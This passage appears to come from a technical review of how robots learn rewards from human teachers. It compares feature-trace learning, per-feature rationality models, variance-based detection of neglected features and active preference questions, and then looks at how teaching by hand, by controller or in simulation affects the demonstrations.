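| One learned, one exact | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| One learned | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Two learned | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Three learned | 0.013 | 0.040 |

If deep IRL had an error of 0.02 on all of these, the trace method would do much better than deep IRL with an exact feature. With three learned features, the trace method would do slightly better if the features' errors were independent and much worse if the errors were shared.

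The table also shows that when errors are independent, a reward with three noisy features is more accurate than a reward with one, because the errors partly cancel. The number of noisy features therefore isn't the problem in itself. The first experiment, unlike the second, had an exact feature that made up half of the reward.

Teaching every feature through the same interface could lead to related errors. Someone who misjudges depth on a flat screen, for example, may do so in every task. But these errors add up only if they are in the same direction at the same arm positions. A person who draws the safe zones around both the laptop and a person too small has made the same mistake twice, but in different parts of the workspace. Bobu and colleagues report the error of each feature separately, not how one participant's errors relate across features, so the true value could lie anywhere between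 the two columns.

The illustration leaves out errors in the weights, which probably also favoured the first experiment, where the corrections only had to set the weight of one new feature. In the hardest task of the second experiment, three demonstrations had to set three weights, and the robot measured those demonstrations with inaccurate features.

### Was it the novices or the mouse?

The data behind the two experiments came from these combinations of teacher and medium:

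| Teacher | Physical arm | Simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Feature traces; all demonstrations for deep IRL; the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights | Feature traces, as a reference for the novices |
| Novice | No data | Feature traces from twelve participants |

The empty cell matters most for a home robot, because its owner would be a novice and would take hold of the real arm.

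Without that cell, the study cannot separate the effect of inexperience from the effect of the simulator. A novice feature from the simulator differs from an expert feature from the physical arm in both respects. Comparing the experts' results on the simulator and the arm doesn't help, because the researchers had selected the experts' simulator traces to match the errors on the physical arm. Even an accurate estimate of how much the simulator worsened the experts' features might not apply to novices, since people who built the interface may cope with it much better than people who have just started using it.

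Experts and novices both taught features in the simulator, but the reward experiments include the expert features only for reference, and the reported tests compare novice features with deep IRL. The study therefore does not quantify how much reward accuracy a robot loses when a novice replaces an expert. It also contains no corrections or demonstrations from novices. The successful rewards in the first experiment combined a novice's feature with an expert's weight.

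Bobu and colleagues mainly blame the simulator, saying that its users could not easily judge distances and that it is hard to draw a path through three-dimensional space on a two-dimensional screen. They advise caution about the second result because deep IRL received only expert data from the physical arm, and they expect clearer benefits once novices can move a real robot. The participants' complaints about the mouse support this explanation, but it is incomplete, because the same participants' traces from the same simulator were good enough in the first experiment. A bad interface can explain why the features were noisy, but the missing exact features, the extra weights or the easier task for deep IRL are also needed to explain why the noise mattered only in the second experiment.

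### Why a noisy trace can beat a good demonstration

A novice with a mouse could be more useful than an expert moving the real arm, and Bobu and colleagues give three reasons why traces are easier to learn from.

A demonstration has to convey both what matters and how much. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop may care about the laptop or may just like curved paths. A trace covers one feature, so the learner has less to infer.

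Traces also cover the bad states that good demonstrations avoid. In the reward experiments, the test states came from all over the arm's reach, so deep IRL had to extrapolate the reward to states its demonstrations did not cover.

Finally, a trace gives evidence about each pair of states along it, so a slip of the hand spoils only a small share of the pairs. A demonstration gives evidence about the total reward of a whole movement, so if the hand slips and the cup passes over the laptop, the learner may infer that the laptop matters less than it had estimated, or that something else made the detour worthwhile.

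The novice experiments do not test this last point, because deep IRL never received a novice's demonstrations. They compare noisy traces with good demonstrations. Noisy demonstrations would presumably have made deep IRL worse and increased the trace method's advantage.

### When the division breaks down

When the robot learns features and weights separately, later demonstrations can change a learned feature's weight but not its shape. For example, if a novice started every laptop trace at the laptop's edge, no weight can make the middle worse than the edge. Deep IRL could in principle correct this mistake with enough good demonstrations, because it doesn't hold any feature fixed.

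Bobu and colleagues accept that wrong structure can do harm and suggest that the robot be able to reject a feature it has just learned. It could check whether the person's pushes make sense given the new feature, or show the person what it has learned and let them decide. They leave both ideas to future work.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) shows that good demonstrations help little when the features are wrong. Its method still learns features and weights from separate sources, taking features from spoken or written corrections and using demonstrations only for the weights. One experiment used simulated expert demonstrations in a small grid world and scored the robot's path from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). An older method that can only add features scored 1.00 when the robot lacked a feature, but 0.59 when an existing feature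 was too narrow, as when a robot avoids laptops but the person wants it to avoid all electronics.

The division also assumes that people can split their preferences into parts, which Bobu and colleagues came to doubt in their work on similarity questions.

Sometimes the scene itself makes a feature hard to learn. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) used traces they had made themselves to teach a robot to avoid a laptop. In a plain scene, Bobu and colleagues' method learned the feature, as did three newer models. The researchers then added a cup, which the robot did not need to avoid, next to the laptop. None of the four models could learn from the robot's movements that only the laptop mattered. Every trace that led away from the laptop also led away from the cup, so more precise traces would not have helped.

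Ngui and colleagues got around this by holding the robot's path fixed and moving the laptop instead. One of their models could then learn a feature close to the true one, which the older method could not do because its input contains too little information about the scene. These results again measure the accuracy of a learned feature. Because the researchers were the only teachers, the results also don't show how novices would edit a scene.

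### Later comparisons

The most direct challenge is *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022). Like deep IRL, its method learns a reward without needing any features. It generates slightly deformed copies of a movement the teacher has demonstrated or corrected, then trains neural networks to score the original above the copies.

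They compared it with the trace method on a physical robot arm, using ten simulated teachers who knew the true reward and gave input that optimised it. In each task, the arm had to reach a goal while staying close to a table, avoiding a laptop or keeping a cup upright. When the robot knew all the features, the trace method did as well as the new one on the table task and had lower regret on the other two. When the robot knew only the distance to the goal, or no features at all, the new method had lower regret on all three tasks.

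This looks like the opposite of what Bobu and colleagues found, and the usual excuse is not available, since no novice was involved. The trace method did not lack data either. According to the procedure, it received ten traces for each missing feature on top of the 20 demonstrations and corrections that every method got. (A later passage in the paper speaks of learning the feature from the first four interactions, which is hard to square with this.)

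One likely reason is that the two learners without features were taught differently. Bobu and colleagues gave deep IRL all its demonstrations in one batch, while Mehta and Losey gave their learner one demonstration and then 19 corrections, each in response to what the robot had just done wrong. In another simulation, Mehta and Losey's method did better with corrections alone than with demonstrations alone, which they attribute to the step-by-step feedback. A learner without features may therefore be much stronger than the deep IRL results suggest, provided the teacher can keep correcting it.

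The two papers also measure different things. Mehta and Losey calculate the regret of the final movement, which can be low even if the reward is badly wrong far from the path the teacher has been correcting. Bobu and colleagues average the reward error over the arm's whole reach, so their measure includes those distant errors. Both results could be right if traces give a more accurate reward overall and corrections give a better movement on the task at hand. Each group was also testing its own method, and may not have set up the other method as well as it could have.

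Shek, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Physical Human Feedback*, question whether small networks trained on structured human input will work in new scenes. They instead train a policy on artificial data in which objects attract or repel the robot. When a person pushes the arm, the robot updates only a short list of numbers for each object, so a single push can be enough. However, this method trains the policy to match the push and does not infer a reward.

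None of these comparisons fills the empty cell. Mehta and Losey had 15 people teach a physical robot arm by hand, but left the trace method out of that study.

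## Teachers who attend to some features and neglect others

A single $\beta$ describes a teacher as equally reliable about every part of a task, which doesn't fit someone who keeps the cup upright but neglects the laptop. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own rationality parameter:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big).$$

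Here $\tau$ is a whole movement, $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ along it, and $\theta_i$ is the feature's weight. If $\beta_i$ is zero, feature $i$ does not influence the movement, however much the teacher cares about that feature.

### How neglect becomes a wrong weight

Suppose the teacher can carry the mug upright or tilted, and around the laptop or over it. Keeping the mug upright and going around the laptop are each worth 2 units of reward. The teacher attends to the tilt ($\beta = 1$) but not to the laptop ($\beta = 0$). The teacher then keeps the mug upright on 88% of trips and goes around the laptop on 50%.

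A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ for both features infers the weights that would produce these percentages. For the tilt it gets $\log(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$, which is right. For the laptop it gets $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$, as if the teacher didn't care about it. Assuming a different $\beta$ for both features wouldn't help, because it would multiply both weights by the same number, leaving the laptop's weight at zero.

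With few trips, the weight can have the wrong sign. In ten trips, there is a 38% chance that the mug goes over the laptop more often than around it. If it goes over seven times, the learner infers a weight of −0.85, which would mean that the teacher likes having coffee above the laptop.

Even a weight of zero on the laptop can make the robot choose the wrong path. Later the robot has to choose between a path that keeps the mug perfectly upright but crosses the laptop, and one that avoids the laptop but keeps the mug only 90% upright. The teacher would value these paths at 2.0 and 3.8. The robot values them at 2.0 and 1.8, so it crosses the laptop.

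Using a separate $\beta_i$ for each feature describes this problem but doesn't solve it. As with a single $\beta$, only the product of $\beta_i$ and the weight enters the formula, so the two can't be inferred separately. With separate $\beta$s, this leaves unclear which features matter, not just the scale of the reward.

### Reading a low β as a missing feature

An earlier approach kept the single $\beta$ but estimated it from the teacher's input. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied robots that lack a feature the person cares about. Their robot considers 19 combinations of feature weights and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100, and updates the probability of every pairing after each demonstration. It judges how good a choice the demonstration was by comparing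 it with 1,500 other movements. If a combination of weights makes the demonstration look like a good choice, the pairing of that combination with a high $\beta$ becomes more probable. If none does, the probability moves to low values of $\beta$ for all combinations, and the robot can infer that none of them explains the person's behavior well.

Twelve people moved a physical robot arm by hand to test this. The three features were efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. The results cover the weights inferred for these features, not how well the robot moved afterwards.

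| What people demonstrated | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Staying away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high β, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Staying away from their own body | No | A low β for all weights |
| Staying away from their own body, from another starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop" with a high β, from some demonstrations |
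| Staying close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, the right weights from all twelve |

The first two cases went as intended. In the third, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot became confident of a preference that nobody was trying to teach. In the fourth, the robot had too little confidence in the preference people were teaching. Its formula added up the height along the whole path, so the best demonstration would have dropped the arm to the table at once and slid it along. Most people lowered the arm gradually, which is natural but looks careless by that formula.

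A low $\beta$ can therefore come from a careless teacher, a missing feature, or a wrong model of how people choose. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of human choice, and that it can mistake a missing feature for slight noise. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still lists distinguishing a missing feature from a wrong choice model as future work. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) adds another possible cause, which is that the person overlooked an option the robot assumes they considered and rejected.

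How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the robot does with a low estimate. When a person corrects the robot with a push $u$, the robot compares it with the most efficient push, $u^*$, as in the feature-trace method:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the assumed cost of effort. The robot learns little from a push with a low $\hat\beta$. This is a sensible response whether the person was careless or was correcting something the robot has no feature for.

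Bobu and colleagues tested the method with another twelve people, none of whom had used the robot before. When the robot lacked the feature that people were correcting, the method brought its movements closer to the desired ones than a fixed $\beta$ did (p = .001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well on this measure (p = .9991).

Learning less is only a partial remedy because it does not identify the missing feature. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) had already acknowledged this about an earlier version of the method. The ambiguity is a bigger problem in the feature-trace method of Bobu and colleagues, where a clumsy push can make the robot ask to be taught a feature it already has.

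Estimating a single $\beta$ helps even less when a teacher neglects a feature. In the mug example, "keep it upright and ignore the laptop" explains the trips very well, so the estimated $\beta$ is exactly as high as it would be for an attentive teacher who doesn't care about laptops. The robot therefore can't tell from $\beta$ that the teacher neglected the laptop.

### Finding neglected features from variation

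Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by comparing a teacher's demonstrations. A teacher who takes care to stay away from a laptop should keep a similar distance from it every time, but if the teacher ignores the laptop, the distance should vary with whatever else shaped the path.

The robot adds up each feature along each demonstration and computes the variance of each feature's totals. A variance that is large for one feature may be normal for another, so the robot needs baselines. To provide them, the researchers simulate a teacher for each possible combination of attended features, with $\beta_i = 80$ for features the teacher attends to and 0 for the rest, and record the variances in samples of ten demonstrations. The robot then calculates how probable the observed variances would be under each possible set of neglected features, multiplies this by the set's prior probability,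 and picks the most probable set. There are 16 possible sets for four features and 256 for eight.

Features that the person doesn't care about also vary widely. To avoid asking about those, the method first uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to discard features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from the two sets together, it assumes a low $\beta_i$ for the neglected feature in the first set and a high one in the second, and the reverse for the other features.

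In simulation, this worked better than asking about randomly chosen features. The score measured the robot's behaviour, using the true reward of the movements that the learned reward ranked highest, scaled between the worst and best available. Neglecting a feature did not always do much harm. When the simulated teacher ignored height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because movements that were good on the other three features also tended to be low.

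Twelve people with moderate experience of robots then taught a physical arm by hand. All of them heard beforehand that the robot should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid electronics and people. They gave new demonstrations either without guidance, after watching the robot's attempt, or after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. The score changed only slightly on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, and fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's attempt (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < .001).

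Most of the gain seems to have come from the learner's assumptions about the demonstrations. When the researchers removed the separate $\beta$s and learned from the same explained demonstrations, the score fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When they used the separate $\beta$s in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were not significant (p ≥ .183). They point out that a robot can't justify those $\beta$s unless it has told people what to focus on. That is a fair defence of the whole procedure, but there is little evidence that the explanations made the demonstrations themselves more informative.

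### From a diagnosis to a question

Asking people for more demonstrations makes them repeat the task they had trouble with. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead generates pairs of movements, and the person only has to pick the better one.

The robot first sorts the features into three groups, using the variance test and the language model as before: well taught, underspecified and irrelevant. It summarises what it learned from the demonstrations as a bell curve over the weights, then edits this belief separately for each group. With invented numbers, where ± marks one standard deviation:

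| Feature | Group | Belief after the demonstrations | Belief before the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup upright | Well taught | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.70 ± 0.10 |
| Distance from the laptop | Underspecified | 0.05 ± 0.10 | Flat: no value favoured |
| Distance from an apple | Irrelevant | 0.20 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 0.10 |

If the true weight for the laptop is 0.7, the belief from the demonstrations is 6.5 standard deviations too low. Standard active preference learning, in which the robot also chooses its own questions, starts from the unedited belief and has to use its first questions to correct this error, which the edited belief doesn't have. For the apple, the pull towards zero depends on how many times out of ten the language model labels the feature irrelevant. If it does so only six times, the range widens from ±0.10 to about ±0.13.

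The robot then picks the pair of movements whose answer it expects to reveal most about the weights $w$:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the robot can't predict the answer, and the second is small when it could predict the answer if it knew the weights. Suppose half of the plausible weights give a 90% chance that the person picks A, and the other half give a 90% chance of B. The question is then worth 0.53 bits. If the probabilities are 60% instead of 90%, it is worth only 0.03 bits, because the answer would be mostly noise. A question is worth nothing if all plausible weights give the same probability of A. Since the edited belief is wide only for the laptop, the best questions are usually about pairs whose two options differ in their distance from it.

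Finally, the robot can tell the person which feature it is uncertain about and ask them to focus on it. It then interprets the answer using a positive $\beta_i$ for that feature and zero for the others. Without this instruction, a person might reject a movement that is further from the laptop because it tilts the cup more, and the robot would have to work out which feature led to the rejection.

### Results with simulated teachers

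Merker and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a utensil near a stove. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant objects. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, then answered the robot's questions. The score was again the true reward of the movements that the learned reward ranked highest.

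Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited belief did 13.0% better than standard active preference learning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Much of the gain came from discarding the misleading belief about neglected features. A version that only pulled the irrelevant weights towards zero did better than the standard method but worse than the full method. But when the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discarded a correct weight and scored lower until the answers made up for the loss.

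Explanations made little difference when the teacher neglected two features. When the teacher neglected only one, the score peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers showed that the laptop mattered, but not how much it mattered relative to the tilt of the cup. Since the method limits the length of the weight vector to 1, raising the laptop's weight to 0.95 would leave at most 0.31 for the combined length of all the other weights. The robot ended up giving too much weight to the feature it had asked about.

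### Results with people

Another twelve people, with an average age of 24, answered questions about the coffee scene on a screen. Each went through four conditions, with the edited or the unedited belief and with or without explanations. In every condition they answered ten questions about each of two neglected features, distance to the laptop and distance to a person. A simulated teacher, rather than the participants, had supplied the flawed demonstrations, and the researchers told the system which feature was underspecified. As in the earlier study, participants knew the four goals in advance.

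After ten questions, both the edited belief (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < .001) and the explanations (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < .001) had raised the score. Either one alone gave a higher score than neither (p = .003 and p = .001, respectively), and their scores did not differ significantly (p = .976). Using both raised the score by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = .002 for the interaction).

Explanations on their own helped with real people, whereas in the simulations, adding them to the standard method eventually made it worse. One likely reason is that the simulated person, when given no instruction, weighed all features correctly at once. Real people find that hard, so they had more to gain from concentrating on one feature.

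Participants found explained questions easier to answer (p = .002) and their purpose easier to understand (p = .026). They also reported a lower workload, about 17 on a 100-point scale, compared with 25 without explanations. They did not feel that the explained questions covered the important parts of the task better (p = .113), and their rankings of the four conditions showed no significant preference.

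Merker and colleagues also compared these workload ratings with those from their earlier study, in which a different group moved the real arm. Physical demand was far lower for the questions (3.8 against 31.7), as one would expect when people click on a screen. Overall workload was not significantly lower (17.4 against 24.2, p = .205).

### When low variance doesn't show care

People can be consistent for reasons other than care. Someone who always reaches across the desk in the same way may pass 10 cm from the laptop on every trip without thinking about it. The variance test does not use the average distance, so the robot would class the feature as well taught and keep a belief that reflects a habit.

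The scene can also keep a feature from varying much, whether or not the teacher attends to it, as when the laptop sits in a far corner. Simulated teachers in the same scene would produce similar variances whether they attended to the laptop or not, so the test couldn't show whether the real teacher did. If the simulated teachers worked in more varied scenes, the steady distance would wrongly suggest that the real teacher was attending to the laptop. Correlated features also cause problems, since a person who carefully avoids one object may avoid another by accident. Merker and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the test treats the variances as independent.

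The opposite mistake is less worrying, because a few unnecessary questions do little harm. A clumsy teacher who cares about the laptop will produce varied distances from it, and the robot will ask about the laptop when it may not need to.

The evidence for the variance test comes entirely from simulated teachers, whose neglect followed the same formula the researchers used to calibrate the test. In both user studies, the researchers supplied the right feature. Neither paper shows that a robot can find out what a real person has neglected.

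### What a language model can know about relevance

GPT-5.2 receives a description of the task, with instructions to judge whether a typical person would consider a feature necessary and to answer no if this is unclear. In the simulations, the irrelevant features were distances to objects such as an apple, a fork and a sponge, and the researchers had set their true weights to zero. Good results therefore show that the model's judgments match the researchers' assumptions about which features matter on a tabletop, but not that it can predict what a particular owner wants. For example, an owner who keeps food in the bowl on the table may well want coffee kept away from it.

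If the language model wrongly keeps a feature, the robot may ask a few unnecessary questions. If it wrongly discards one, the robot doesn't ask about that feature. When questions come with an explanation, the learner also sets the feature's $\beta_i$ to zero, so no answer can correct the mistake. Asking the model ten times offers limited protection, because all ten answers to the same prompt can be wrong for the same reason.

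In their first paper, Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could name the features it is unsure about and ask the person whether they matter before collecting demonstrations. This would help with wrongly discarded features only if the robot also asked about some of them.

### Whether people attend to what the robot names

The study with the physical arm gives some evidence that people follow the instruction. Most participants reported emphasising the named feature, and they differed more from one another in other respects. When the robot asked about distance from a person, the spread between participants in distance from the laptop was 3.4 times as large as it was without guidance.

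The named feature's average score in that task barely improved, from 0.412 without guidance to 0.418 with an explanation, while the spread between participants rose from 0.022 to 0.099. Merker and colleagues think that people understood the request in two ways. Some demonstrated a comfortable working distance, while others moved the arm as far away as they could, so both groups attended to the feature but taught the robot different things about it.

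Comparisons avoid part of this difficulty because people only have to recognise the better movement. But the learner assumes that the other features have no influence on the answer, and some participants resisted judging by the named feature alone. One was unsure how much priority to give it, and another liked balancing the features themselves. Suppose such a person rejects the movement that is further from the laptop because it tips the cup. If the robot is deciding between a laptop weight of +1 and −1, and the movements differ by one unit of distance, this answer multiplies the odds that the person wants the cup near the laptop by 2.7.

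The comparison study can't show how often this happened because its explanations changed both what people read and how the learner interpreted their answers. Unlike in the study with the physical arm, the researchers did not test the two changes separately. Small positive values of $\beta_i$ for the other features would make the learner less vulnerable to such answers. Merker and colleagues propose broadening people's attention as the robot becomes less uncertain, but they leave open when to do so and whether changing the instruction midway would confuse people, which they say future studies should test.

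## Teaching by hand, by controller and in simulation

A teacher can know exactly what they want, attend to everything that matters, and still produce a movement they did not intend, because the movement has to pass through a device. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, express this as

$$(s,a) \sim \phi_x(\pi_H(s), \rho).$$

Here $\pi_H(s)$ is what the person would do in state $s$, $\rho$ describes how the robot and its surroundings respond, and $\phi_x$ is the change that medium $x$ makes to the action. The learner sees only the result. For example, a joystick makes it easy to move in straight lines, so a joystick demonstration may be straighter than the person would have liked. Nearly all experiments on teaching media measure how well a robot replays or copies the demonstrations, not what it infers from them.

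### What the teacher can feel and see

Someone who guides a real robot arm by hand can feel when a joint reaches its limit and when the gripper presses against something. They also see the scene directly and in full depth. But the arm is tiring to move, and participants in *Versatile Demonstration Interface* often blocked the robot's camera with their own hand or arm. Pushing the robot can also change things the person meant to leave alone, which *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) calls unintended corrections. For example, a person who pushes a mug away from a laptop may also tilt it, and a learner that updates every weight would infer that they wanted the tilt. To avoid this, the paper assumes that the person means to change one feature at a time, as Bobu and colleagues also do.

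Teachers using a controller usually can't feel what the robot touches. A spacemouse, a 3D joystick that controls both movement and rotation, gives no force feedback, so the Versatile Demonstration Interface uses lights and sounds to warn people when they are close to the force limit. A virtual reality (VR) controller lets the robot follow the person's hand, but in the study by Li and colleagues, people had to keep resetting it to make large rotations. But controllers can scale movements down for delicate work and keep the teacher away from dangerous materials.

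Working remotely also changes what the teacher sees. In *PUPPET* (Vats, Groshev and colleagues, 2026), 30 people used the same physical robot to move a cylinder from a table to a shelf. They worked in the room, through three camera views on a monitor, and in a VR copy of the laboratory. After one learning trial, the task took 72.1 seconds in the room, 95.0 on the monitor and 68.7 in VR. People used the same keyboard and joystick in the room and on the monitor, so the 23-second difference is a fairly good measure of how much working from camera views slows people down. The VR result is harder to interpret because the headset users also steered with their tracked hands. The median delay between command and motion in VR was only 31 milliseconds, so the study provides little evidence about slower connections.

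A simulator on an ordinary screen shows teachers a flat picture and doesn't let them touch the robot. The novices who taught Bobu and colleagues' robot had both problems and also had to use a mouse.

### Hand-guided data and the missing force

Li and colleagues compared hand guidance, a VR controller and a spacemouse on a physical robot arm with seven joints. The tasks were opening a drawer, turning a glass upside down and pressing the pump of a hand sanitiser. One demonstrator, who had never used any of the three methods, practised them equally. The demonstrator gave 100 demonstrations per method for each task, switching methods after every ten. The researchers trained a separate policy on each set of 100 demonstrations and tested it in 20 trials.

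Hand-guided data gave the best policies for the drawer, by a large margin, and for the glass, but worse policies than teleoperated data for the sanitiser. This is because hand guidance records where the arm went but not the commands that would move it there, so the robot has to replay the movement and work out the commands from the distance between its current position and the recorded one. This works when the arm moves freely, but pressing a pump takes mostly force rather than movement, and a robot that aims for the recorded position may not press hard enough.

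Li and colleagues had no force sensor. When a replay failed, they repeated it with a correction based on the first replay's error. The corrected replay operated the pump, but its commands were jerky and the policy learned poorly from them. The demonstrator had pressed the pump correctly, but the recording didn't capture the force. A reward learner would have the same problem if one of its features was how hard the robot presses.

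Twelve computer science or engineering students then tried all three media. Half considered themselves experts in training robot policies. The students needed less practice with hand guidance before they felt ready (p = .038) and found it less frustrating, but more physically demanding (p = .016). Most preferred it for controlling the robot, yet most would choose teleoperation to collect a large dataset.

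Li and colleagues suggest combining a few hand-guided demonstrations with a larger number from VR. Policies trained on such mixtures had success rates about 20% higher on average than those trained on one medium. With 100 demonstrations of the glass task, however, the policy trained on the mixture succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 70% for hand guidance alone, a difference of one success in 20 trials.

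These policies all depend on one person's demonstrations. The six non-experts' data were so noisy and varied that the researchers left them out of the analysis of data quality. The study therefore can't show which medium gives the best policies when novices teach.

### Hand guidance, joystick and gestures

Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, worked with less experienced teachers. Of their eight participants, seven had never steered a robot with gestures and five had never guided one by hand. Each person taught a physical arm to pick up a peg, touch a measurement point with a probe and wrap a cable around a fixture. Across three media and several versions of each task, the participants gave 168 demonstrations. The robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times in the scene where it had recorded them, so the results measure the quality of the recordings,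 not of a learned policy or reward.

| Task | Measure | Hand guidance | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | Successful replays | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| | Length of demonstration | 17.4 s | 26.1 s | 38.2 s |
| Probe | Successful replays | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| | Length of demonstration | 19.5 s | 39.2 s | 41.6 s |
| Cable | Successful replays | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |
| | Length of demonstration | 24.0 s | 65.3 s | 74.8 s |

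The differences in time are large, but the differences in success rate could easily be due to chance. Each success rate for the cable comes from 16 demonstrations. If replays of the same demonstration tend to have the same outcome, changing the outcome of one demonstration shifts the rate by about six points, which is more than the gap between hand guidance and the joystick. The joystick's lead on the peg amounts to about two demonstrations.

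Participants rated the mental demand of hand guidance at 1.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for the joystick and 3.7 for gestures. The joystick was the least physically demanding. Everyone found hand guidance easiest, although two people would rather use gestures in future.

Most failed replays came from poor handling, such as a slipping grasp, a misaligned probe or an unfinished wrap, and few came from misunderstanding the goal. Joystick users had to break a movement into separate shifts and turns, and gesture users sometimes lost the hand tracking. The participants were trying to do the same thing in all three media, so if a learner inferred different preferences from the three sets of recordings, the differences would come from the devices.

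Other ways of demonstrating a task can work better than hand guidance, even when the robot is within reach. In *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (2024), people gave drawing demonstrations about eight times faster with a tracked virtual marker than by moving the robot, and the drawings were more consistent. Of the nine participants in the Versatile Demonstration Interface study, six liked a detachable hand tool best, three preferred hand guidance, and none chose teleoperation. People seem to demonstrate best with little machinery between their hand and the task, although a robot may not be able to reproduce the movements they make that way.

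### What novice operators see

Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, kept the robot and the controls the same and changed only how the robot's hand looked on the screen. Participants used hand tracking to make a simulated five-fingered hand put a mug into a box. Eighteen novices with no skill in operating robots saw one of three versions of the hand:

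- its real shape
- 11 highlighted points at the fingertips and joints
- the same points with only the five on the thumb and index finger highlighted

Highlighted points also brightened near the mug. Each novice practised until they had succeeded 20 times and then made 100 attempts. Four experts, who had researched robot imitation or operated robots in competitions, saw only the real shape.

The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group, and repeated this with five different samples. One type of policy took as input a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera, which always included the real shape of the hand. The other took only the 11 points on the hand and two on the mug. The policy columns show success within 400 control steps.

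| What the operator saw | Successful attempts | Policy with point cloud | Policy with key points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices: real shape | 53% | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Novices: all points highlighted | 59% | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Novices: thumb and index finger highlighted | 74% | 46.3% | 57.3% |
| Experts: real shape | 90% | 62.0% | 70.0% |

Novices who saw the thumb and index finger highlighted succeeded in 441 of 600 attempts, compared with 320 for those who saw the real shape. But the highlighted group's demonstrations produced the weakest novice policy when the policies used the point cloud. When the policies used key points, the same demonstrations produced a policy that scored 11 points higher (p = .039) and was the strongest novice policy, though by only one point.

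Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that designers should choose the operator's view and the policy's input together, because operators respond to what is on their screen, and a policy can't learn those responses if its input lacks the same cues. This is reasonable, but the results only partly support it. By this argument, demonstrations from novices who saw all the points highlighted should also have benefited from the switch to key points, but they did not. Demonstrations from novices who saw the real shape gained 8.7 points from the switch, even though these novices had never seen the key points.

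The groups were also small, with only six novices in each. Standard deviations between people were 17 to 26 percentage points, so the differences in successful attempts may partly reflect who ended up in which group. The five training samples don't reduce this uncertainty because they all draw on the same participants. After transfer to a physical robot, each point-cloud policy succeeded in five to seven of ten trials, but ten trials are too few to rank the policies.

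### The same people in simulation and on a real robot

In *AR2-D2* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), ten people used five techniques to demonstrate two tasks, moving a cube and stacking three cubes. They controlled a simulated arm with a keyboard and mouse or a 3D mouse, and a real arm by hand or with a VR controller. In the fifth technique, they moved the objects with their own hands while a phone or tablet added a virtual robot to the video.

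The video method took 22.1 seconds for the first task and 29.5 for the second, compared with 41.6 and 61.4 for hand guidance. People succeeded about equally often with these two techniques, and significantly more often than with the other three. One of those three was the VR controller on the real arm, so using a real robot was not enough to produce good demonstrations. The study can't separate the effect of simulation from that of the input device, because nobody used the same device on both the simulated and the real arm.

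Duan and colleagues also trained policies for a real robot to handle particular objects, such as a computer mouse and a plastic bowl. Policies trained on simulated data succeeded 3% to 30% of the time, depending on the object. Policies trained on physical demonstrations succeeded 30% to 83% of the time when the demonstrations used those same objects, but only 0% to 17% when they used other objects. Much of the difference between simulated and physical data could therefore be due to whether the data contained the objects being tested.

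*Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (2022) is closer to preference learning. In VR, 24 non-experts drew the paths they wanted a robot to take around them. The researchers trained a controller on these preferences and showed participants its behaviour on a real robot. Participants rated the change from the virtual to the real robot as very natural (4.5 out of 5), but they gave no demonstrations on the real robot to compare with the virtual ones.

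No published study appears to have had the same people teach a preference both in simulation and on a physical robot, then scored the two inferred rewards against a common ground truth. *DexDirect* (2026) shows how to vary one part of the teaching medium while holding the rest fixed. Ten newcomers used three interfaces that differed only in how the user moved the robot's hand through space, with the same arm, hand, finger control, visual feedback and tasks. The study counted successful attempts within a time limit and did not infer a reward.

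### When a clumsy detour looks like a preference

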